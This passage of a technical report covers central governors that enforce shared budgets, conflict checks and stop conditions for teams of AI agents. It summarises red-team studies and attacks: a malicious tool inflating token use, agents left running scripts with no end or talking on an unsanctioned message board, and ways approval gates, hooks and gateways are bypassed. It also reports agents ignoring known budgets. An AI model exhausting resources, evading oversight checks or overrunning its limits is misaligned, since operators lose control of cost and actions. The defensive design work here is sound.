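# Central governors for multi-agent AI systems: shared budgets, conflict checks and stop conditions

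## What a governor does in a team of AI agents

A central governor is a software component that checks the actions of several AI agents against the limits for their joint task and can refuse, delay or stop any action. Developers need one once agents work in parallel, because each agent has only its own part of the record, which does not include the total spending or the list of files that other agents are changing. The governor keeps the whole record and applies the limits before a call goes out.

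Teams of AI agents are still fairly new. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on talks with companies and found that few of them deliberately connect agents to one another. Coding is the exception, since commercial coding tools already start several worker agents that handle parts of a job at the same time.

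### Agents, tokens and runs

In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. For example, if the model outputs a request for a web search, the harness runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input. The request and its execution together are one tool call. A run consists of every agent, model call and tool call that a single task sets off until the work ends.

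Models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Providers usually charge for both input and output tokens.

In an example team of five agents, an orchestrator receives the task of updating a company's payment software to comply with a new tax rule and divides up the work. Two researchers look up the rule and the software's documentation, a coder changes the code, and a reviewer checks the changes. The agents have three tools: web search, a file store, and a ticket system in which the company lists its open jobs. The operator limits the run to 1,000,000 tokens, 200 tool calls and 60 minutes for all five agents together.

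Nobody can say beforehand whether a million tokens will be enough. The main reason is that the harness typically sends the whole conversation with every new model call, so the operator pays repeatedly for text the model has already processed. Suppose the coder starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each round adds 2,000 tokens of output and tool results. The input to call number n is then 5,000 + 2,000(n − 1) tokens, and the total input over n calls is 5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1). Ten calls take 140,000 tokens. Twenty take 480,000, so one worker can use nearly half the team's budget even when nothing goes wrong. The number of rounds the coder needs also depends on what the tools return. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting token use, likewise attributes the difficulty to the fact that any action can trigger new model calls, each carrying the context from earlier steps.

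Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how far costs vary. They ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 real problems from public code repositories. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Later papers often quote the extreme, where some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34 between reruns of an identical task description. Asking the model for an estimate does not help much, because in the tests by Bai and colleagues the models' forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were systematically too low. A trial run helps more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one that cost eleven cents cut the typical error in forecasting other runs of the same task from 161%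 to 36%.

All of these figures come from single coding agents. Workers in a team depend on each other, so their overruns and underruns cancel out less than they would if the workers were independent. For example, a vague finding from a researcher means extra rounds for the coder and then for the reviewer.

The most tokens a single model call can use is known before the call is sent. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence against attacks that waste an agent's tokens on this fact. Its system counts the input tokens in advance and caps the output, so the call cannot use more than the sum of the two. A run, however, has no such limit unless something outside the agents sets one.

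### Who assigns, who reports, who can refuse

The governor is separate from the orchestrator and the monitor, though people often confuse them. Suppose a team is limited to 200 tool calls, and a worker requests a web search that would be the 201st. The orchestrator, which splits the task and hands out the parts, may have given the worker the part that led to the search. A passive monitor would record and chart the call and perhaps send an alert, but the search would have run by the time somebody read the alert, and others might have followed. The governor receives the request before the search runs, finds that the team has used its 200 calls, and refuses the request.

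Two common safeguards fall short of this. One is an instruction in the agent's prompt. Peng and Wu (2026) point out in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* that a prompt can tell an agent to respect a budget but cannot block the action itself. The other is a spending cap at the model provider. This cap does block calls, but it cannot enforce a separate limit for each agent in a session or a total across several providers, according to *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets.

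One program can fill more than one of these roles. In the design by Chen and colleagues, a trusted component called the Host handles orchestration by deciding which subtask may start next, and it also keeps the spending records. The Gateway, a logically separate part of the Host, allows or blocks each model and tool call. A designer can therefore tell whether a system has a governor by checking what happens to a call that breaks a limit, rather than by relying on component names.

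A governor can do more than refuse a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives its governor six possible responses at each checkpoint and treats plain "allow" and plain "deny" as the two simplest. Delay is the obvious response to add to these two. If the reviewer asks to read a file while the coder is still saving it, a two-second pause is better than refusing the request or returning a half-written file.

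### Three duties

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a team of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because some failures arise only when agents interact. In a later report, they link several of these failures to information about a task being scattered across the agents, with no single record of all of it. A governor keeps such a record and uses it in three main ways.

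The first is to enforce the global budget, the limit on what all agents in a run may use together. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write a budget as a list of resources, where each resource i has a limit bᵢ and a running consumption cᵢ(t), and the run must keep cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i at once. So the example team has to stop at 200 tool calls even if it has used only 400,000 tokens. Now suppose that after 40 minutes each of the five agents has used 190,000 tokens. No single agent's use looks alarming, but the total is 950,000. By the arithmetic above, each agent's next call needs close to 30,000 tokens of input, so the remaining 50,000 will cover only one of the five calls the agents are ready to send.

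The governor's second duty is to check whether a proposed action conflicts with something another agent has done or is doing. Suppose the coder saves a new version of the tax table, and then one of the researchers, which had read the old version, saves a copy of it with a corrected rate. Each write is valid on its own and both agents get a success message, but the coder's changes are lost. Actions on separate resources can also conflict if they count toward a shared limit. Peng and Wu give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both requests are checked while the total is still 9, so both pass, and the team ends the day at 11. Neither agent could have found the conflict by examining its own transfer.

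The third duty is to apply stop conditions, which are rules fixed in advance that end a call, an agent or the whole run. Suppose the reviewer rejects the coder's change and asks for a source. The coder asks a researcher, the researcher returns the same web page as before, the coder resubmits, and the reviewer rejects the change again. Each agent has answered a reasonable request, and only a record of all their calls shows that the loop has repeated six times without changing a file. (Ye and Tan give a second-hand account of a similar loop that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.) *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 paper on agents that run computer networks, says such rules should be explicit and mechanically enforceable. Its examples include an exhausted budget, missing evidence, repeated contradictory observations and any request that exceeds the agent's permissions.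 A program can detect an exhausted budget by comparing two numbers, but contradictory observations are harder to detect because someone must first define what counts as a contradiction.

### Where the idea and the word come from

Programs that share out work among themselves are much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers that distribute tasks by negotiation. A computer with a task announces it, idle computers bid, and the announcer, now the "manager" of that task, awards a contract to the bidder it ranks highest. The contractor may split its task and announce the parts in turn. Smith's worked example was a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Smith discusses resource allocation at length, but only in the sense of balancing the load between machines. As Ye and Tan observe, the protocol settles who should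 do a task but not within what bounds. Its messages describe the task, the conditions for bidding and the deadline for bids, but have no field for a spending limit. The closest it has to a stop condition is a termination message, with which a manager ends a contract and every subcontract still open under it.

The word "governor" entered the field through electronic institutions, which are software environments, such as online auctions, with fixed rules for agents that different parties have written and that may misbehave. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a system for running these institutions in which each outside agent could communicate only with its own governor. The governor forwarded the agent's messages to a scene manager, the component in charge of one activity, which checked them against the rules. In the paper's example auction, a buyer tried to bid for zero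 units at 18 euros; the scene manager rejected the bid as invalid, and the governor reported the failure to the buyer. Governors also tracked their agents' obligations, such as payment after an accepted offer. The first governors were therefore gatekeepers for individual agents, not central controllers. AMELI did have one component with an overview, the institution manager, which admitted agents and kept information about all participants and activities.

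Designers of current systems mostly use other names for the central component. Chen and colleagues use "Host" and "Gateway". Peng and Wu divide the work between a policy engine, which evaluates the rules, and a coordinator, which ties the decision to the action so that the decision still holds when the action takes effect. Engineers also use the terms "supervisor" and "control plane" loosely. In many agent frameworks, a "supervisor" is an orchestrator that cannot block a call.

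Smith deliberately left out a central component. No computer's failure could completely block the negotiation in his network, and when a contractor broke down, its manager could announce the task again. But no machine kept a total for the whole network. A governor can keep that total, but it can enforce a limit on the whole team only if every call passes through it. A single unrecorded route would make the count wrong, so Chen and colleagues let the platform keep the passwords for models and tools, which prevents agents from bypassing the Gateway. If the Gateway stops answering, the five agents either stop too or carry on with no limit. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure, and the more of the team's actions a governor covers, the more of the team's work depends on it.

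## How a team of agents runs out of control

Designers accept this dependence because a team without a common limit can overspend badly even when every agent does its job. An overrun can happen in five ways: a loop has no stop condition, agents repeat each other's work, retries multiply, agents start further agents, or the harness re-sends a growing conversation at every step. The cost of each is simple to calculate, but each also makes the others more expensive.

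### Loops without an effective bound

Every agent runs in a loop, and whether it runs out of control depends on the condition that ends the loop. In many programs the model supplies this condition, because the harness keeps going for as long as the model's output contains a tool request. That usually works. Suppose the reviewer accepts the coder's change with a probability of one in five each round. The loop then takes five rounds on average, and the chance that 20 rounds pass without an acceptance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A company that runs the task a thousand times should expect about twelve such runs. But this calculation assumes that the probability stays at one in five however many rounds have failed. If the reviewer insists on a source that does not exist, the probability is zero in every round, and only a limit from outside ends the loop.

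Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published code for loops of this kind. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it. It first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits, because each agent framework (a software library for building agents) expresses these differently. It then maps which steps can lead to which and finds every group of steps that can lead back to its own start. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and each pass makes a costly call or adds to the stored text.

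The next step is to test whether a limit covers the loop. IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether the loop repeats: a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, or the state of an outside system. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, since the model may never produce that output. A fixed number counts only if it restricts the path that repeats. In the example team, the harness might allow the coder ten model calls per assignment but let the reviewer send the work back any number of times. Each rejection would then start a new assignment with ten more calls, so nothing would limit the outer loop between coder and reviewer.

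Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects written in Python. It found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and a language model cut the list to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that the tool had not connected with the loop, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Unbounded retries were the most common type, with 17 cases, followed by repeated tool calls (16) and chats between agents without a turn limit (14). One case comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as sample code. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no maximum number of retries. Most of the frameworks involved already offer a setting that would prevent such loops, but developers leave it out, disable it or attach it to the wrong loop.

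IAL-Scan found confirmed unbounded loops in 47 of 6,549 agent projects (0.7%), but this figure doesn't establish how common such loops are. The tool's precision of 91.9% (68 of 74) describes only the alerts it raised, and its recall, the share of all existing loops that it finds, is unknown. By checking the alerts of two simpler AI-based methods, Hou and colleagues found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They did this only within the 264 projects that already had candidates, so any misses in the other 6,285 projects remain unknown. The filtering step is also unstable, as three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. The 68 loops are therefore a minimum for this collection of code. They also show only that a program could repeat without end, and finding out whether it does requires running it.

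Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed running agents. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines. In one case study, a researcher made four attempts to trap agents in a loop:

- The researcher asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed. The agent checked for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
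- The researcher then asked the agent to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file. The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Two agents compared notes on their projects. One of them took its own earlier messages for those of a twin, but it cleared up the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
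- Two agents had instructions to answer each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. They were still doing so after nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens.

The nine-day conversation, the case people are most likely to quote, used only roughly 6,700 tokens a day. At that rate, it would have taken about five months to use up the example team's million tokens, but the team's 60-minute limit would have ended it on the first day. The background scripts are harder to catch, because a script that runs on its own uses no tokens and may outlast the run that created it. A governor that counts only model calls would not detect it.

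The researcher set up these loops on purpose, so they show that such loops can happen, but not how often. The case study started from a false alarm, when an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Repeated work

Agents repeat each other's work because each one has only its own conversation, and a result reaches another agent only if somebody passes it on. If the tax rule and the software's documentation together fill 15 pages, and all four workers read every page, the team makes 60 calls when 15 would fetch everything once. The 45 redundant calls use 22.5% of the limit of 200. In general, k agents that each fetch the same m items make km calls, of which (k − 1)m are redundant. Each copy also enters a separate conversation, and the harness sends it again at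 every later step.

Some repetition is useful. A reviewer can catch a researcher's mistake only if it reads the tax rule itself, not just the researcher's summary. A governor that removes duplicate calls therefore has to distinguish useful repeats from wasteful ones.

There is little data on how much duplication costs. A 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues includes step repetition, in which agents redo steps they have already completed. Shapira and colleagues cite it as a source on circular exchanges between agents in seven frameworks. In the blog post *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, Goryachev (2026) adds that the taxonomy is based on 1,600 recorded runs and that failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Those rates cover failures of every kind, so they don't show how often repetition increased costs.

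ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account from GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform for running agent teams. GetOnStack said that agents loaded entire sets of documentation for each request. This raised usage from an expected 1,000 tokens per request to 45,000, and the daily cost from $30 to $1,350, both 45-fold increases. But GetOnStack told the story to promote a product meant to prevent such failures, and no independent source confirms it.

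### Retries that multiply

Retrying is a sensible response to a brief fault, but when several layers of software retry independently, the number of requests multiplies. Suppose the company behind the web search stops responding. The search tool contacts it three times before reporting a failure, the network library contacts the search tool three times, and the harness repeats the whole procedure three times. One search by one researcher then sends 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the search company, and the researcher receives a single error message. If the model then requests the search twice more, the total is 81. In general, L layers with r attempts each send rᴸ requests. Removing one of the three layers would reduce the 27 requests to 3² = 9. Lowering r from three to two would reduce them to 2³ = 8 and still let every layer recover from a brief fault.

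Retries also tend to come when a service is already overloaded. ZenML's summary describes a tool server that answered within half a second in tests but took 47 seconds when 1,000 agents used it at once. If each of three layers had given up after 30 seconds and retried, the 1,000 requests could have become 27,000. Engineers call it a cascade when a failure or burst of activity in one agent triggers more of the same in others.

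Some retries have no limit. In LiteRAG, one of the projects Hou and colleagues examined, a planner repeatedly requests a plan from a model until the program can process the answer. The program discards the error each time, so if the model keeps producing malformed plans, the program will keep calling it.

### Agents that start agents

In some systems an agent can start sub-agents, which can start sub-agents of their own. If each agent starts three others, down to four levels below the first agent, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. A fifth level brings it to 364. With b sub-agents per agent and d levels below the first, the total is (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

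The number of agents matters because each one uses tokens before it achieves anything. If each agent has 5,000 tokens of instructions, the first model calls of 121 agents use 605,000 tokens, or 60% of the example team's budget. Limits on individual agents do not contain this growth, since 121 agents limited to ten tool calls each could still make 1,210 calls, six times what the whole team may use.

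Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its research system had started too many sub-agents. Goryachev puts the system's token use at about 15 times that of a single chat and attributes much of this to agents that duplicate or misunderstand each other's work. But a research task is a much bigger job than a chat, so not all of the extra use is waste.

### Conversations that grow

As in the coder's case, re-sent text makes long conversations far more expensive than short ones. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 more per step, the total input over n steps is 1,000n(n + 1) tokens. Ten steps use 110,000 tokens and fifty use 2,550,000, which is 23 times as many tokens for five times as many steps. A single agent would exceed the example team's entire budget at its 32nd step. Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but it still grows with the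 square of the number of steps.

The same arithmetic is a reason to use a team. If five agents take ten steps each, they use 550,000 tokens in total, about a fifth of what one agent needs for fifty steps. The saving disappears if the agents have to pass long messages back and forth, or if one of them gets stuck and its conversation keeps growing. In 19 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, the stored text could grow until it no longer fit into the model's input.

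### How one mechanism feeds another

In a normal run, the example team might need 38 model calls, with ten each for the coder and the two researchers and four each for the reviewer and the orchestrator. If each agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and its input grows by 2,000 tokens after each call, the team's input totals 484,000 tokens, less than half the budget. If each model call leads to one tool call, the team also stays far below its limit of 200 tool calls.

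Now suppose the search company's service stops responding shortly before the end. The reviewer rejects the coder's change and asks for a source, and the coder passes the request to both researchers. Neither researcher can see the other's error messages, so each runs the same search, which sends 27 requests and fails. Both return the page they already had. The coder resubmits the change, and the reviewer rejects it again. Each round adds two model calls for the coder and one each for the reviewer and the two researchers.

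| Failed rounds | Input tokens so far | Tool requests sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 484,000 | 38 |
| 1 | 599,000 | 95 |
| 2 | 728,000 | 152 |
| 3 | 871,000 | 209 |
| 4 | 1,028,000 | 266 |

The team passes 200 requests in the third round and a million tokens in the fourth. The agents do the same work in every round, but token use rises from 115,000 in the first round to 157,000 in the fourth because the conversations grow longer. If the orchestrator reacts to the delay by starting three more researchers after the second round, their first searches add 81 requests, bringing the total to 233 before the third round begins.

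When a limit takes effect depends on what it counts. By the end of the third round, the agents have requested 53 tool calls, and the retry layers have produced another 156 requests. A governor that counts only the agents' own requests would let the run continue until the tokens ran out.

### Deliberate exhaustion

An attacker can cause this kind of growth on purpose. Older attacks induce a model to write one extremely long answer, and a cap on output length limits the damage. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through a tool that the agent has good reason to use. The attacker controls the tool, and the tool's replies lead the agent through a series of long, unnecessary calls before it gets the result. Each call stays within the length cap, but the cap does not limit the number of calls. The user still receives a correct answer in most cases.

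The attack multiplied the average output per task by up to 658, from 87 tokens to 57,255, for Mistral Large on one of two sets of test tasks. This multiple is so high partly because the model's normal output was short. Llama 3.3 produced more text under attack, 81,830 tokens, but its normal output was 260 tokens, so the increase was 315-fold. The smallest increase across the six models was 65.5-fold. Zhou and colleagues ran all the tests in a simulator, with tasks that normally need a single tool, so the multiples may not apply to longer jobs.

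For the example team, 57,255 output tokens would be less than 6% of the budget. But if the agent wrote that text in ten equal rounds and the harness re-sent the earlier text each time, the agent would also process about 258,000 tokens of additional input. Checking the final answer does not help, because the answer is correct. In the tests, filters on prompts and monitors of the agents' steps rarely detected the attack. A limit on total token use would still stop it, because the governor can refuse the next call without recognising an attack.

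Outsiders can exhaust other resources too. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own the agents sent them about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, and the email server then stopped working. The agents had not warned their owner. Limits on tokens, tool calls and time might not have prevented this, because they don't cap storage.

### Incident reports and surveys

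The most widely repeated incident is the $47,000 loop between two agents, which Ye and Tan also recount and Goryachev presents as documented. The retellings lead back to a single account, which ZenML attributes to GetOnStack. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who made the incident public. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on the blogging site Medium and that the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025.

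The weekly costs in the account, $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 short of the reported $47,000. Okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original did not itemise, but offers no evidence for this. Anhaia contradicts this explanation, insisting that the $47,000 is real and describing all of it as charges for model use. The retellings also add details. Okodi names the four agents but admits that the names are illustrative, and Anhaia quotes a message that one agent supposedly kept sending, without citing a source.

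None of these writers provides an invoice, a log or a second witness, and several have a commercial interest: GetOnStack sells a platform, Okodi a monitoring product and Anhaia a book about agents. The story is best treated as unverified. *Agents of Chaos* shows that two agents can keep each other running for days, but the $47,000 figure is not a reliable estimate of what such a loop costs. In Fortune, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an executive's agent wasted $1,000 in tokens, though this is also a single anecdote.

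The available survey on how common overruns are comes from Cognizant (2026), an IT services company that sells software for controlling AI costs. It questioned 250 people who manage technology spending, all directors or above at companies in the US, the UK and India with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 97% reported that an agent session had at some point exceeded its expected cost or activity. Bai and colleagues found that the cost of repeated runs of the same task often differs by a factor of two, so almost any company with many sessions will have had one that exceeded expectations. A smaller group, 36%, reported a material effect on budgets or operations, but the published summary does not define "material". Neither figure measures the share of sessions that go wrong.

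The survey's results on safeguards are its most useful, because respondents can check whether a control exists more easily than they can judge whether a past session was excessive. Only 32% of respondents had a mechanism that automatically stops an agent stuck in repetition, making it the least common safeguard in the survey. Fewer than half (46%) had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows.

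## Where to place the governor, and whether it should be code or a model

To stop an agent automatically, a company has to put a check between the model's output and the resulting action. It can write the limit into the prompt, attach code to the agent framework, send all calls through a gateway, or use the operating system the agents run on. A check close to the model has more information about the purpose of an action but is easier to get around than one close to the machine.

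### Four places for the check

A limit in the prompt adds almost no overhead, and the model can plan with it. But agents are poor at tracking their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five agents to estimate at each step how much more budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between how well agents did this and how well they did the tasks was only about 0.35. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents knew their token budget, but some still carried on until the harness cut them off.

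Taking a tool away works better than asking an agent not to use it. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a drug discovery system, where fixed code hides the expensive simulation tools from the agents that search the literature. The operator of the example team could likewise give only the orchestrator access to the ticket system. Restricting tools rules out a whole class of actions, but it can't hold the team to 200 tool calls, because a fixed list of tools doesn't count the team's calls.

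A hook is code that the framework runs before or after each step. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, Errico (2026) rates this placement highest for context, since a hook can read the user's request, the conversation and the model's reasoning. But a hook can miss actions that happen within a step. If the coder writes a script that contacts a website 300 times, a hook on the tool that runs scripts registers only one call.

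Frameworks also come with their own controls, such as an approval gate that pauses a run until a person decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the pause holds back another action in the same step as the approval request. In all five frameworks with this kind of gate (counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately), the other action went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. Across 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did.

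The leak matters only if models request such combinations. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs on ten tasks that Khan wrote to make such combinations possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the leak had no effect. An operator can't count on that, since a new model or a different task could trigger the leak.

A gateway runs outside the agents' code, and the only change to that code is the address to which the agents send their calls. The gateway receives each tool's name and parameters, so it can tell a call that searches from one that closes a ticket. According to Errico, it doesn't cover local files, shell commands or direct connections to databases and websites. It also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the harness passes it on.

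Programs must go through the operating system, using system calls, to access files, connect to the network or start new processes. An agent's code can't avoid a check on these calls without breaking into the core of the operating system. But a system call contains little information about its purpose. It may show that a process sent 4,000 bytes to an address, but not whether those bytes were a search or an email, or how many tokens they contained.

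Designers can supply some of the missing context. *AgentSight* (2025) combines system calls with intercepted network traffic to link what an agent does with what its model was asked to do, but it only observes. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also blocks requests. It first checks each request against a prepared list of rules. If no rule covers the request, it sends the request to a language model, along with the task and the tool call that led to it. It stores the model's answer for the rest of the run, so a repeated request doesn't need another model call.

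| Placement | Information available | What it can block | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Task and conversation | Nothing | The model may ignore or misjudge the limit |
| Framework hook | Request, conversation, reasoning, tool parameters | Calls that pass through the hooked code | Scripts and direct calls |
| Gateway | Model and tool calls with their parameters | Calls that pass through the gateway | Local files, shell commands, direct connections |
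| Operating system | Files, connections and processes | Any system call from a monitored process | Purpose of the action, token counts |

For the example team, the gateway is the best place for the governor because it can count tokens and tool calls across all five agents. The operating system should support it by letting the agents' processes connect only to the gateway. The prompt should still state the limits so that the agents can plan.

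None of this works when a company rents agents that run on the vendor's machines. In the specification, Errico therefore asks vendors to call the customer's check before each action and wait for the answer. If a vendor doesn't offer this hook, the customer can only decide which accounts and data to give the agents.

### Every call, with its origin

A limit on a whole run holds only for the routes that the governor covers. Security engineers call full coverage complete mediation, and designers easily overestimate how close they are to it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 routes from the agents to the system passed the check. The author later listed the routes again with a test program, found that 43 of 59 passed the check, and withdrew the claim. The known gaps include six system calls.

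Listing the covered tools isn't enough, because different tools can have the same effect. The coder can change the tax table through the file store or with a shell command, and a rule on the file store doesn't block the shell command. *Metis* (2026) therefore argues that a gate should report which routes to an effect it covers. Messages between agents are also routes, so a governor has to watch the group as well as each agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case where supposedly isolated agents communicated at scale on an unsanctioned message board.

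Khan's remedy for the approval leak also depends on coverage. SoundGate is an external program that must admit every action before it takes effect, and it holds all of a run's actions while a person decides. In tests, it blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about one millisecond per write. Khan says the guarantee applies only to actions that reach the gate. The operating system can force network traffic through it, but shared files and other local channels need separate rules.

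A governor must also be able to identify which run made each call. Programs usually identify themselves to a model provider with an API key, which works like an account password. If the example team shares a key with ten other runs, a gateway that counts by key can track the company's spending but can't determine whether this run has passed a million tokens. Microsoft raises this objection to ordinary gateways in its account of TokenOps, its cost-control system for agents, which attaches a run identifier to every call. A gateway can still enforce a limit on the run if it receives that identifier with each call.

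The call should also name the agent's parent. Otherwise, a researcher agent that has used up its allowance could start a sub-agent, which the governor would treat as a new agent with its own allowance. *Agent libOS* (2026) prevents this by counting every call against the agent that makes it and all its ancestors. If a sub-agent uses 8,000 tokens, the system adds 8,000 to the totals of the sub-agent, the researcher and the orchestrator. The run's total rises by only 8,000, because the orchestrator's total already includes its descendants' usage.

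The harness has to attach these identifiers, since a model could write a false one by mistake or because of instructions on a malicious web page. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) goes further and gives each operation a signed permit that lists the chain of agents behind the operation, the recipient and the maximum cost. The gateway verifies the permit before accepting the operation. The paper proves that spending then stays within the budget, assuming no operation can bypass the gateway.

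### When the budget stops the next thought but not the email

Many companies count model calls at a gateway while the harness runs the tools directly. The blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* describes how this setup can enforce a budget too late. When the model returns an output with several tool requests, the gateway counts its tokens but compares the total with the budget only when the next model call arrives, after the harness has carried out the requests.

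Suppose the example team has used 975,000 tokens, and the orchestrator's next call takes 24,000 more. Its output contains requests to mark the tax job as done, close two related tickets, and email the customers who were waiting for them. The harness carries out all three. The call after that would take the total past a million tokens, so the gateway refuses it. The run has stayed within its budget, but the customers have been told that the software is ready before the reviewer has finished checking it.

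Routing tool calls through the same checkpoint closes this gap only if the governor also has a rule for the email. A token limit alone would let the email through, because sending it uses hardly any tokens. The blog post proposes a separate account for actions, with four classes: "free" (such as a search in a test environment), "cheap" (a change the agent can undo), "expensive" (a message to a customer or a payment) and "one-way" (an action nobody can reverse). Under its rule, the governor would refuse an external email once a user has used 80% of the token budget but allow a harmless search at 99%.

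The classes are useful, but the 80% threshold is hard to justify, because an email that announces unfinished work does the same damage at 10% of the budget as at 80%. A better rule would depend on the state of the work, with the governor holding the email until the reviewer has approved the change. The post is an argument and gives no data on how often such cases occur.

### What code can decide and what it can't

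A program can check a total against a limit in a fraction of a millisecond, and the same inputs always lead to the same decision. An engineer can test the rule before a run and find out afterwards why it fired. But a rule against identical calls compares only their text. If a researcher agent searches for "new tax rate 2026" and then for "2026 change in rate of tax", the rule finds no repetition, though the second search is probably pointless. The rule would also count it as repetition when a reviewer agent reruns the same test after each of the coder's changes, even though the reviewer should do that.

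A language model can usually tell these cases apart, but asking it about every call takes a lot of tokens. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration*, from the documentation of Bernstein, a scheduler for coding agents, estimates that a model acting as manager reads 5,000 to 20,000 tokens and writes 500 to 2,000 each time it assesses the situation. Bernstein's developers have a reason to favor high figures, since their scheduler runs on fixed code, and a governor's model might need less text. At these rates, though, checking the example team's 38 model calls and 38 tool calls would take between 418,000 and 1,672,000 tokens. Even the low figure is almost as much as the 484,000 input tokens that the agents need for the work.

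A model therefore has to review selected steps, and something that uses less compute has to select them. A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Assume that one review takes 10,000 tokens. An average model call in the normal run has 12,700 input tokens, so a review that can prevent only one such call must succeed 79% of the time to save as many tokens as it uses. A failed round between the coder and the reviewer uses 115,000 tokens. If the governor triggers a review only when it detects such a round, a success rate of 9% is enough.

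### A model that reviews selected steps

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, added to existing agent teams, works this way. It covers three kinds of interaction: messages between agents, tool calls, and retrievals from an agent's memory. A framework hook collects a record of each step with the model's output, the tool calls, the results and any error. A filter without a language model then decides whether the step needs a review. It calls the model in any of these cases:

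- The step produced an error.
- The agent has reached a multiple of a set number of steps, eight in the main test.
- The agent's last few tool calls, five in the main test, were all identical.
- The result is longer than 3,000 characters.
- A sub-agent has delivered its final report.

The model receives the overall task, the agent's task, its recent steps and a summary of the latest one. If the filter flags possible wasted effort, the model also receives the history of the whole team. It can then approve the step, add a hint to the result, replace the result with a corrected or shortened version, or start another agent to verify a fact. The reason for the review limits these options. For possible waste, the model may only approve the step or add a hint, and for an overlong result, it may only shorten the result.

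SupervisorAgent is not a governor as this report uses the term, because it can reduce a team's waste but can't keep the team within a limit. Its hook receives each step together with the result, after the tool call has already happened, and none of its four interventions refuses an action.

The main test used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, with GPT-4.1 as the model for all agents. Without supervision, the agents used 527,760 tokens per question and answered 50.91% correctly. With SupervisorAgent, they used 371,120 tokens, 29.68% fewer, with the same accuracy. The supervised total includes about 57,000 tokens per question, roughly 15%, used by the supervisor itself. The average time per question rose by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds. The savings were smaller than the headline 29.68% when Lin and colleagues allowed more attempts per question, at 16.62% with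 two attempts and 26.45% with three.

Results on the other five test sets were more modest:

| Test set | Change in tokens | Score without supervisor | Score with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | −23.7% | 92.07 | 92.68 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | −18.9% | 30.00 | 36.67 |
| GSM-hard (arithmetic) | −9.0% | 74.33 | 75.50 |
| MBPP (programming) | −6.6% | 85.68 | 84.43 |
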